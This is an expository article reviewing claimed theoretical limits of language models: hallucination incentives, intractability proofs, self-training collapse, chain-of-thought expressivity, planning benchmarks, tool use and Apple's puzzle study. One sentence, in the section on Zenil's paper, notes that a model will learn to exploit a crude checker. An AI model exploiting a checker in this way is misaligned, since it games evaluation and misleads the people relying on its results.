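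Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that it often doesn't because of how tests are usually graded. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then earns $1/365$ of a point on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose $363/365$ of a point on average, and guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50 percent sure. This part of the paper is an argument about incentives, so unlike the inequality, it needs evidence from trained models.

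Of these results, the OpenAI paper's is the most relevant to practice because it connects the error rate to quantities that developers can measure or change, such as how often a fact appears in the data and how a test scores a blank answer. But even within this line of work, the definition needs checking. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who also co-wrote the OpenAI paper, a fact is anything that the distribution of training documents contains. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a hallucination is then any statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one, while a false statement that Wikipedia contains doesn't count.

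### Human behaviour or any behaviour

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition "is intrinsically computationally intractable". They infer that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys". The IT news site Computable reported that there would never be enough computing power to reach human-level general intelligence through machine learning.

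The theorem concerns a problem called AI-by-Learning. A learner receives examples from a distribution $D$, each of which pairs a situation $s$ with a person's behaviour $b$ in that situation. It has to find a program $A$, no longer than a given limit, for which

$$\Pr_{s \sim D_n}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n) .$$

Here $n$ is the size of the situation's description, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains the ones that would be human-like in situation $s$. The fraction is the success rate of choosing at random, so the program only has to beat chance by a margin $\epsilon(n)$, which may shrink as $n$ grows, but no faster than some power of $1/n$. This requirement is far weaker than human-level cognition. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately chose idealised conditions to get "a reliable lower-bound" on the difficulty of the real task.

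The proof is a reduction, meaning that it turns any solution to this problem into a solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be hard. In Perfect-vs-Chance, we receive strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and must decide whether some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. We are promised that one of these is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard.

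Suppose we had a machine that solves AI-by-Learning quickly. We could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", then test the program it returns on fresh examples. If the program is right 51 percent of the time over 40,000 examples, luck is very unlikely to explain it, so a perfect program must exist. If repeated attempts never clearly beat 50 percent, there is probably no perfect program. The machine would give us a fast method for an NP-hard problem, and few complexity theorists believe such a method exists.

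Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the flaw to an inconsistent definition of $D$, which is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal argument but can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from in the reduction. A machine that learns human behaviour might fail completely on the artificial strings of Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the reduction doesn't work. The original paper's appendix avoids this problem by requiring the machine to succeed "regardless of the distribution". The proof can then work, but the theorem is about learning arbitrary functions from examples, which researchers have known since the 1980s to be infeasible.

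Guerzhoy shows how much the proof would rule out by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by content. The mathematics stays the same, so learning to classify these photographs should be intractable too, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones, which is a trivial task.

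Human writing is an even closer example, with the text so far as the situation and the next word as the writer's behaviour. A program that picked among 100,000 tokens at random would match the writer about once in 100,000 tries, and language models match far more often. At the lengths tested so far, learning already meets the formal standard for one large class of human behaviour. This doesn't make the models human-level, because the standard is so low. The definition requires much less accuracy than human cognition achieves, but over a much wider range of distributions.

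Van Rooij and colleagues do require that a fast program be able to sample from $D$. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij treats this restriction as significant, but replies that it still allows distributions unlike anything people do. For example, the "behaviour" could be the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows how to learn the pattern from examples.

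Guerzhoy thinks that repairing the proof would first require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Another route would be to point out that people can carry out algorithms, including ones whose results are hard to learn. But people have little working memory and usually need pen and paper for this. Learning may become much easier if the training data include their written steps, and without those steps the problem may become unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key.

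A repair would probably also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional networks learn quickly from photographs because their design suits the structure of images. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch-language site for the study of Dutch, reported on a talk by van Rooij and described the problem as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Every practical learning method makes such assumptions. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that any known method has the right assumptions for human cognition, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable.

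### Self-improvement as imitation

A blog post cited a theorem by Hector Zenil as proof that AI cannot improve itself. The theorem concerns a model that trains repeatedly on a mixture of outside data and its own output. Zenil wrote in the first version of his paper, *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (2026), that such a system undergoes "inevitably degenerative dynamics" as the share of outside data tends to zero. He later revised the paper and retitled it *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026).

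Let $P$ be the true distribution of the data, $Q_t$ the model's distribution after $t$ rounds, and $\alpha_t$ the outside share. The next model trains on

$$P'_t = \alpha_t P + (1 - \alpha_t)\, Q_t .$$

With no outside data, two things go wrong. First, rare material disappears. If one sentence in a thousand mentions some topic and the model trains on a thousand of its own sentences, the topic is missing from the sample with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent. A model that copies its sample closely will then never mention the topic again. Second, each round shifts the model's averages slightly at random, and these errors add up because nothing corrects them.

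A constant outside share prevents this in the idealised case where the model fits its training mixture exactly. After $t$ rounds,

$$Q_t = \big(1 - (1-\alpha)^t\big)\, P + (1-\alpha)^t\, Q_0 ,$$

so the influence of the starting model $Q_0$ fades away. Even with only 1 percent of outside data, it is down to about 0.7 percent after 500 rounds.

The collapse requires the outside share to tend to zero, but that alone is not enough to cause it. Suppose the outside share is a half in the first round, a third in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on. In the same idealised case, only 1 percent of the starting model's influence remains after 99 rounds, even though the share tends to zero. The amount of data also matters, because Zenil's drift result assumes that each round adds an error of the same typical size. If the sample doubled every round, the variance from sampling would roughly halve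 each time, and its total would stay below about twice the first round's, even with no outside data.

The definition of outside data is broad enough to exclude many systems from the theorem. Zenil counts as outside data any signal "whose truth value or generating process is determined independently of the model's current distribution". A program that learns chess by playing against itself generates all its own games, but the rules determine who won, so the results count as outside data. Zenil states that systems with fixed axioms, external objectives or unchanging checkers don't meet the condition for collapse.

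Zenil limits this exception elsewhere in the paper. He argues that no perfect checker exists for open-ended subjects such as language or physical reality, that a checker which is itself a trained model can collapse too, and that a model will learn to exploit a crude checker. He concludes that the impossibility results hold wherever no formal, executable environment encodes the truth. The theorems don't establish this, because a laboratory measurement, though imperfect, doesn't depend on what the model predicts and so counts as outside data by his own definition. His warning about crude checkers is reasonable, but exploiting a checker is a different failure from the collapse in the proof.

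The theorem also defines improvement unusually, as moving closer to $P$, which in the main application to language models is human text. A model that reached $P$ exactly would write just as people already do. A system that found better proofs than any in its training data would move away from $P$ and so count as getting worse. Zenil uses a standard result about information to argue that a closed loop cannot increase "intelligence", but the result limits only information about $P$. A system can still work out new things from information it already has, as when a chess program finds strong moves from the rules alone.

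The revised paper also narrows the claim about current AI. Zenil writes in the abstract that leading developers now combine neural networks with symbolic methods, gives Fable and Astra as examples, and describes such systems as "no longer purely statistical LLMs". He still considers them limited. But if his description is right, his collapse theorem doesn't cover the systems most likely to take part in their own improvement.

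## Limits on a single pass and limits on written reasoning

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about an early kind of neural network. Each of the network's fixed detectors takes input from part of an image, and the network outputs yes if the weighted sum of the detectors' outputs passes a threshold. Minsky and Papert proved that such a network can tell whether the number of dots is odd only if at least one detector takes input from the whole image. Many readers took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general, and Minsky and Papert encouraged this by guessing, wrongly, that extra layers would not help much. A network with more layers can do the same task with units that each take only two inputs, by combining results in pairs. The theorems were correct, but they didn't cover the networks that researchers were routinely training by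 the late 1980s.

People can misread the TC0 ceiling in the same way. It applies to a transformer that answers in a single pass, but today's reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer.

### How a written token adds depth

In a single pass through a 32-layer network, a result computed in layer 5 can feed only into layer 6 and above, at the same position or a later one. Once a result reaches layer 32, it can only help choose the next token. That token then enters the next pass at layer 1, so all 32 layers can work on it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. Two tokens therefore allow a chain of up to 64 layers, and a thousand tokens allow one of up to 32,000.

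The generated token is the only information that returns from the model's top layer to its bottom layer for the next pass. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most 17 bits, while the vector it came from holds thousands of numbers. Later passes can also read earlier vectors through attention, but only from a lower layer into a higher one. One token is enough for the five cups, since seven bits can distinguish the 120 arrangements.

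Extra tokens therefore add no serial depth if their content is known in advance. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies transformers that receive blank tokens after the prompt. The hardware can process all the blanks at once, so they add parallel work without making any chain of steps longer. With polynomially many blanks, an idealised fixed-depth transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Li and colleagues cite a matching experiment, in which a model that wrote a row of dots instead of its reasoning did no better than one that answered directly.

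### What a given number of steps can reach

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, measured how much the written tokens add. Let $t(n)$ be the number of tokens a transformer may write before answering an input of length $n$, and let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the set of problems that some transformer can solve under this limit. They proved that

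$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n) ,$$

where $\mathsf{TIME}$ and $\mathsf{SPACE}$ contain the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve with that order of steps or memory. A second upper bound limits the running time to roughly $t(n)^2 + n^2$.

The proof of the left-hand side builds a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, with one token for each step. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape by moving a head back and forth. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved, so the text serves as the machine's memory. To take the next step, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position, then looks up the last symbol written there.

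Attention complicates this because it computes averages. At position $i$ the network gets $x/i$ when it needs $x$. Merrill and Sabharwal solve the problem by putting $x/i$ and $1/i$ into a vector and scaling it to length one, which removes the $i$:

$$\phi(x) = \frac{(x,\, 1,\, -x,\, -1)}{\sqrt{2x^2 + 2}} , \qquad \phi(q) \cdot \phi(k) = \frac{qk + 1}{\sqrt{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}} .$$

The product on the right equals 1 only when $q = k$, so the attention score is highest for the tape cell that the network needs to read.

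| Tokens written for an input of length $n$ | Merrill and Sabharwal | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | Within TC0 | Within AC0 at constant precision, or TC0 at logarithmic precision |
| On the order of $\log n$ | Within L (logarithmic memory) | The same limits as with none |
| On the order of $n$ | All regular languages, including the five cups | All regular languages |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly P | Exactly P/poly (P without the uniformity requirement) |

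The two papers give different bounds for a model that writes logarithmically many tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal's upper bound is L, which contains NC1, so it doesn't rule out solving the five-cups problem, though they know of no reasoning problem where so few tokens help. Li and colleagues' bound does rule it out, if TC0 differs from NC1. To see why, suppose that a model can write only zeros and ones. Twenty tokens then allow about a million texts. A circuit can examine all of them at once and keep the one in which every token is what the network would have written next. With $c \log_2 n$ tokens there are $n^c$ texts, so the circuit has polynomial size, and the check adds only constant depth. With $n$ tokens there are $2^n$ texts, too many for a polynomial-size circuit to examine this way.

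This is another asymptotic result, and it doesn't show that twenty tokens of written reasoning are useless on a real prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000, even four tokens allow $10^{20}$ texts, so nobody could build the circuit.

The positive results also depend on idealised designs. Merrill and Sabharwal use one network for all input lengths, but its numbers use more bits as the input and the written reasoning get longer. Its attention divides the weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens and excludes the current token, and the network uses a slightly more general form of the usual normalisation step. Li and colleagues keep the number of bits constant and use ordinary softmax attention, but they allow a separate network for each input length. Each network computes one logic gate per token, and its position encodings contain the wiring diagram of the circuit it simulates.

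With unlimited tokens, transformers can simulate every Turing machine, according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). Like any computer, they still can't solve undecidable problems. With polynomially many tokens, a single transformer also can't solve every NP-hard problem unless P equals NP.

### Training with and without the steps

Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch in three ways. Some learned only to give the answer. Others learned to write correct partial results and read them back before answering. A third group, called "hint", had the same partial results as training targets but never read them back. This group serves as a control because partial results give a network more information to learn from, even if they add no serial depth.

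On the five-cups problem, the answer-only networks were right about 20 percent of the time, the same as guessing among five positions. This held at every length from 6 to 36, with one layer or twelve. The second task was to square a number repeatedly, keeping the remainder after division by a prime. The accuracy of the twelve-layer networks on this task fell from 52 percent at length 6 to 11 percent at length 126. Networks that read back their partial results learned both tasks well.

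The answer-only failures are weak evidence for the theorem, because the same kind of network also did no better than guessing at adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7, even though that problem is in TC0. The hint networks are better evidence. With the extra targets, shallow networks learned the addition task at moderate lengths, but networks did well on the five cups only when they read back the steps.

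Even this comparison doesn't isolate the theoretical limit. According to the line Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their results on depth, a twelve-layer network can learn to follow about 55 rearrangements in a single pass. They used a closely related task and lengthened the training sequences in stages, so a different training method might have helped some of the failing networks succeed. The experiments in the comparison also supplied the correct working during training, so they didn't test whether a model finds such a procedure by itself.

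### A thousand swaps

Suppose we ask a model to write the whole arrangement after every swap. It starts with (1 2 3 4 5). Swapping positions 1 and 3 gives (3 2 1 4 5), and swapping positions 3 and 5 then gives (3 2 5 4 1). For each line, the model only has to find the next swap, copy the previous line and exchange two entries. Adding more swaps doesn't make each line harder, except that the model has to find its place in a longer prompt.

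Li and colleagues write each arrangement as seven tokens: five digits and two brackets. A thousand swaps therefore take 7,000 tokens of working. In a 32-layer network, this allows a serial chain of 224,000 layers, far more than the task needs.

| What the model writes after each swap | Tokens for 1,000 swaps | Tokens for 1 million swaps |
|---|---|---|
| The red ball's position | 1,000 | 1 million |
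| All five positions, in brackets | 7,000 | 7 million |
| A sentence of 20 tokens | 20,000 | 20 million |

If each swap in the prompt also takes seven tokens, a model with a million-token limit can follow about 71,000 swaps with the bracket notation. At 100 tokens a second, the working takes 70 seconds for a thousand swaps and would take more than 19 hours for a million, which a short program could process in about a second.

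The theory doesn't prove that a model has to write anything to track 1,000 swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal's balanced tree handles that many in 45 layers, so some choice of weights would let an 80-layer model do it in one pass. With 32 layers, the same construction is only guaranteed to handle 64 swaps. A 32-layer model might still combine the two methods by writing out the arrangement about once every 60 swaps. That would take about 120 tokens, provided its few spare layers were enough to pick out the right block of swaps.

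### Lower bounds on the working

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved limits on how short the written reasoning can be for several problems. The number of tokens must grow at least in proportion to $N$ for the parity of $N$ bits, the middle digit of a product of two $N$-digit binary numbers, and the median of $N$ numbers. For deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links, it must grow with the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points. These results don't depend on any conjecture.

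The proof for parity fixes some input bits so that the attention heads attend to them. Each written token then depends on only a limited number of the bits that are still free. If the written reasoning grows more slowly than the input, we can fix all of those bits too, which determines every written token and hence the answer, while most of the input remains free. Flipping any free bit changes the parity but not the answer, so the answer must be wrong for some input.

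The locking step relies on Amiri and colleagues' assumption that each head takes its information from exactly one position. Real heads can average over many positions, which in principle lets a transformer compute parity without any written steps. Under the one-position assumption, Amiri and colleagues prove that no polynomial number of blank tokens is enough for parity. With averaging, a polynomial number is enough for every problem in TC0, including parity. It is an open question whether a more realistic transformer could *learn* to solve these problems with much shorter working. The bounds also cover only the worst case.

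Short working seems to fail in practice. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers to compute the parity of up to 500 bits, writing out the running parity as their working. The networks still succeeded when the working contained only every second or third step, but failed when it left out many more. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, also wrote working whose length grew at least in proportion to the length of the input. If the cups behave like parity, writing one arrangement per 60 swaps would be hard to learn.

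The number of tokens needed depends heavily on the method. Multiplying two 1,000-digit binary numbers by the school method, written out in full, takes on the order of a million tokens. Amiri and colleagues give a method based on the Fourier transform that takes on the order of $N \log N$ tokens for $N$-digit numbers, or about 10,000 here if the constant is one. The difference is even larger for finding a path among 1,000 points with 5,000 links. The list of links takes about 100,000 binary digits, and Merrill and Sabharwal's general construction uses a number of tokens quadratic in that length, or about 10 billion. A systematic search outward from the starting point takes about 50,000 tokens.

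Longer written reasoning also takes more computation per token, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. Doubling its length roughly quadruples the total number of comparisons between tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably intractable in practice. The equality with P therefore shows that written reasoning removes the single-pass limit, but not that a model can solve any particular problem in P with a practical amount of computation.

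### Ordinary precision

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction relies on very small differences in attention score to distinguish neighbouring tape cells. The formula for $\phi(q) \cdot \phi(k)$ puts the score for cell $q+1$ only about $1/(2q^4)$ below the score for the correct cell $q$. Many models store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two and a half significant decimal digits. If the software rounds the scores to this format, cells 4 and 5 already get the same score. With 32-bit numbers, the first tie occurs at cell 64.

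Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) avoid this weakness in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*. They write positions in binary and use only the values −1, 0 and 1 inside the network, so the right token always scores clearly higher than the others. Their transformer uses ordinary softmax attention and needs one token per step of the Turing machine, up to a constant factor. They calculate that bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens. However, depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the longest computation, so supporting longer computations requires a somewhat larger network.

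They also analyse models that summarise their own reasoning. The model periodically writes a summary, and the software deletes everything before it. The context then needs to hold only the information the computation still needs, although the total number of tokens written still grows with the running time. This helps most when a small problem needs a long search. It helps less with the cups, because the swaps the model has not yet used must stay in the context.

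To test their theory, Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by trying a digit, following its consequences and backing up after a contradiction. With summaries, the models reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size without summaries failed once the context passed a certain length. Making those models larger helped, but moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. These results fit their theory better than the earlier one, in which longer written reasoning requires more precision. However, the test covers only one task with a prescribed method, and they warn that their theorems overestimate what transformers learn on simpler state-tracking tasks.

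### Constant time per token

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, and his colleagues drew a much stronger conclusion in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). They argued that a language model "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own" because it takes the same amount of time to produce every token. Kambhampati's *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) contrasts principled reasoning with giving correct answers from memory and pattern finding, and notes that such reasoning often involves a computationally hard search.

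The argument has some merit when the answer is a single word. But like Sikka and Sikka's theorem, it applies a limit on one token to the whole answer, and a model that writes out its reasoning can use more tokens on a harder question. A Turing machine also takes constant time per step, yet it can carry out any search if it runs for long enough. The results on written steps support the same point about transformers. They show that constant time per token doesn't rule out principled reasoning, but they don't show that trained models reason this way.

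Longer reasoning isn't proof of good reasoning either. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) reports that models usually succeeded less often on tasks where they reasoned for longer, and concludes that extra reasoning time is unlikely to overcome their limits. The correlation alone can't support that conclusion, because harder tasks take longer and cause more failures. The finding that success falls as the number of required steps rises is more informative.

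### Planning tests from 2023 to 2026

Kambhampati's other evidence came from tests of planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Programs can check the plans. As a control, researchers can replace the names of actions and objects with meaningless strings. This doesn't affect a conventional planning program, but a model that relies on familiar words should do worse.

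*Planning with Transformers* (2026) describes experiments from 2023 in which language models rarely found valid plans by themselves and did much worse when the names in the problems were disguised. PlanBench, a test set from Kambhampati's group, became a standard measure of planning ability. Its block-stacking tasks use at most five blocks, and their shortest solutions take at most 16 steps.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder tasks, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, gave the models no tools and checked every plan with a program. They also ran leading planning programs for comparison, giving each one 30 minutes and 8 gibibytes of memory per task.

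| System | Tasks solved out of 360 | Tasks solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

These results contradict the claim that language models can't plan on their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro also used many more reasoning tokens when the names were disguised, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. The time it takes therefore varies with the difficulty of the task, contrary to the constant-time argument.

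Memory could still explain part of the success. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the disguised names. But it solved seven fewer tasks with the disguised names both in those four domains (97, down from 104) and in the four it never recognised (134, down from 141). If recognition were the main reason for its success, we would expect a much larger drop in the domains it never recognised.

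The tasks also require less search than "planning" may suggest, because any valid plan counts. A simple method for stacking blocks always works. It puts every block on the table, then builds the goal from the bottom up, using at most four actions per block, or 1,908 for 477 blocks. Gemini often used this method, and written steps make this kind of long but routine procedure possible. Finding the *shortest* plan is NP-hard, and Corrêa and colleagues report that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage there.

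Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and computational hardness doesn't explain all the failures. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that can require a lot of search, it solved 15 of 45 tasks and the best planner solved 22. But it solved only 36 of 45 tasks about running a lift, where taking the passengers one at a time always works and all three planners solved all 45. In Rovers, a planetary exploration domain, it solved 16 and the best planner solved 34. Slips in long plans or a shortage of tokens could explain some of these failures.

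The models in this comparison also use far more hardware than the planners. The planners run on one processor core and typically finish within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of graphics memory.

*LexiCon* (2025) tested five reasoning models, including GPT-5 and o3, on planning tasks with constraints on what must happen during the plan. The models' performance fell sharply as the number of constraints increased.

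## Counting what tools and external memory add

Corrêa and colleagues gave the models in their planning tests no tools, so the network had to generate every step of a plan as text. Most AI agents can pass part of their work to an ordinary computer. The bounds on transformers don't apply to that part, but the bounds on computers still do.

### One tool call

A developer describes the available tools in the prompt. To use one, the model writes a request as ordinary tokens, such as a short Python program between two agreed markers. The software around the model detects the closing marker, pauses the model, runs the program on a normal processor and adds the printed output to the context as text. The model then continues writing.

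Suppose a file lists the swaps in the five-cups puzzle, with two positions on each line. A model could find the red ball, number 1, by writing this program:

```python
cups = [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]
for line in open("swaps.txt"):
    a, b = map(int, line.split())
    cups[a-1], cups[b-1] = cups[b-1], cups[a-1]
print(cups.index(1) + 1)
```

The program takes roughly 70 tokens to write, whether the file holds ten swaps or ten million. Each forward pass is still limited to TC0, but the passes only have to produce the same program for every file, which a fixed-depth network can do. The program's loop then runs the long chain of dependent steps on the processor.

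If the swaps are in the prompt, the model has to copy them into the program. That can take as many tokens as writing out the whole arrangement after each swap, but copying is easier because each copied swap depends on one place in the prompt, while each arrangement depends on the one before it.

A model with tools still has to recognise the problem, choose a method, implement it correctly and interpret the output. Web Directions argues that proofs about unaided transformers rest on assumptions that don't hold for agents with tools, so they don't establish how good the combination can get. This is true of circuit and communication bounds, but NP-hardness and undecidability results also apply to the combination, because a model plus a computer is still a computer.

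### Universal with an external memory

A language model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt, and limits the length of its prompts, has a finite number of possible inputs. It is therefore no more powerful than a machine with a fixed, finite memory. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that adding an unlimited external memory removes this restriction for Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B without retraining.

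The memory is a dictionary that stores values under names. A small program fetches the current instruction from it, fills in any stored values the instruction refers to, and sends the result to the model as a prompt. The program then searches the reply for assignments, such as "store 1 at the current position", carries them out, and fetches the next instruction. The loop ends when the next instruction is "halt".

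Schuurmans used this loop to imitate a universal Turing machine, one that can run any other Turing machine's program. The machine has 15 states and two tape symbols, and each state becomes one prompt template. In state A, for example, the machine always moves right, but it switches to state B if it reads a 0 and stays in A if it reads a 1. The prompt gives some worked examples, then both actions with their conditions, and the model has to return the right action. There are 30 combinations of state and symbol, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 distinct prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29 and got the correct reply each time. Since the model always picked its most probable token, the same prompts should keep producing the same replies, so the simulation stays correct for any number of steps.

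The model contributes little to this computer. A table with 29 rows could replace it, and the system would still be universal. Even the arithmetic that moves the tape head is done by the surrounding program. To solve a problem this way, a person has to choose an algorithm and encode it as zeros and ones on the tape, so the theorem gives no evidence that the model could choose or write one itself.

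It is also not evidence that the model is reliable on any other prompt. Schuurmans calls the model's behaviour "brittle" and reports that some other models failed. He could not get reliable results for "if, then, else" conditions, so he rewrote them all without the "else".

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) says the result is weakened by its need for an external program to manage the memory. It argues that ordinary token-by-token generation is enough for universality, though extensions such as external memory "undoubtedly have practical benefits". If a model is universal with or without the extra memory, universality can't explain why the memory helps in practice.

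### Multiplying two 50-digit numbers

The school method multiplies the first number by each digit of the second, giving 50 rows of up to 51 digits, and then adds the rows. Suppose each digit takes one token, although many models group digits together. The rows take about 2,550 tokens, and writing a running total after each addition takes about 3,700 more. A model might also write out every digit operation, such as "7×8+5=61", at eight tokens each. With about 2,500 multiplications and about as many additions, that takes about 40,000 tokens.

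With Python, the model writes `print(a * b)`, replacing `a` and `b` with the two numbers, then copies the printed result into its answer.

| | Rows and totals only | Every digit operation | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens the model writes | 6,300 | 40,000 | 210 |
| Digit operations the network must get right | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Digits to copy into the program and the answer | 0 | 0 | 200 |

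In the written method, a wrong product, a lost carry or a row shifted by one place will usually make the answer wrong. With the tool, the model can still miscopy a digit or choose the wrong number type. Ordinary JavaScript numbers keep only about 16 significant digits, so the same multiplication loses most of the answer's digits without an error message. The model may also not use the tool.

### Apple's four puzzles

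In June 2025 a team at Apple tested how well reasoning models carry out long procedures without tools. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could vary:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the disc puzzle that Sikka and Sikka mention, the model may never put a larger disc on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers on a line change sides by sliding forward into the one empty square or jumping over a checker of the other colour.
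- In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.
- In Blocks World, the model rebuilds two stacks of blocks as one stack in a given order.

Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move counted as failure. The main comparison was between two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" mode on, and versions of the same models without long reasoning. On small puzzles, the non-reasoning versions did as well or better. The reasoning versions did better at medium sizes, but the accuracy of both fell to zero at larger sizes.

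| Puzzle | Fewest moves for size $n$ | Approximate size at collapse | Moves at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | $2^n - 1$ | 8 discs | 255 |
| Checker Jumping | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ | 4 of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | Grows roughly in line with $n$ | 3 pairs | 11 |
| Blocks World | Grows roughly in line with $n$ | 30 blocks | At least 30 |

The puzzle size at which performance collapsed depended on the model. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved 18.2 percent of its attempts with eight discs and none with nine. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

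Models solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that needed about a hundred moves, yet failed at River Crossing puzzles that needed eleven. A limit on the number of serial steps doesn't explain this difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing examples are rare on the web, so the models had less opportunity to learn them, which would make training the cause of the collapse.

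Shojaee and colleagues also tested the models with an algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. For Hanoi, this is less surprising than it sounds, because the algorithm is a standard programming exercise that the models probably knew already. Their failures therefore probably came from carrying it out.

When critics raised this point, Shojaee and colleagues answered with a second test on Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar. But the prompt gave a trial-and-error search algorithm, which tries every legal move and backs up at dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to do the whole search. The test didn't supply a direct method, in which the two colours take turns in runs of fixed lengths. The Checker Jumping result therefore doesn't support the claim that models fail even when they only have to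 execute a solution.

### Which objections hold

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Lawsen and the AI model Claude Opus. A later version names only Lawsen, because the site that hosts the paper doesn't allow AI authors.

Their first objection is about output length. According to the original abstract, the Hanoi tests "systematically exceed" the models' token limits at the points of failure. The later version softens this to "risk exceeding". 9to5Mac (2025) reports that Lawsen cites outputs in which a model wrote "The pattern continues, but I'll stop here to save tokens."

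At ten tokens a move, the solution for eight discs takes 2,550 tokens, about 4% of the 64,000-token limit. Twelve discs take about 41,000 tokens and thirteen take about 82,000. The objection is therefore right for thirteen discs or more, and Shojaee and colleagues removed sizes above twelve from their revised version. But the objection doesn't explain the collapse at eight discs, where the first wrong move came at around move 40 or 50 of 255, long before the model could run out of tokens.

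Lawsen argues for a limit at seven or eight discs using a different estimate, which Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) repeat in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*. The estimate assumes that the model rewrites the full list of moves at every step, which takes about $5(2^n - 1)^2$ tokens. Seven discs would then take about 80,600 tokens, yet models with a limit of 64,000 solve the seven-disc puzzle. Su and colleagues also ran the puzzle with up to eight discs and a limit of 30,000 tokens, and accuracy still collapsed even though no answer was cut off.

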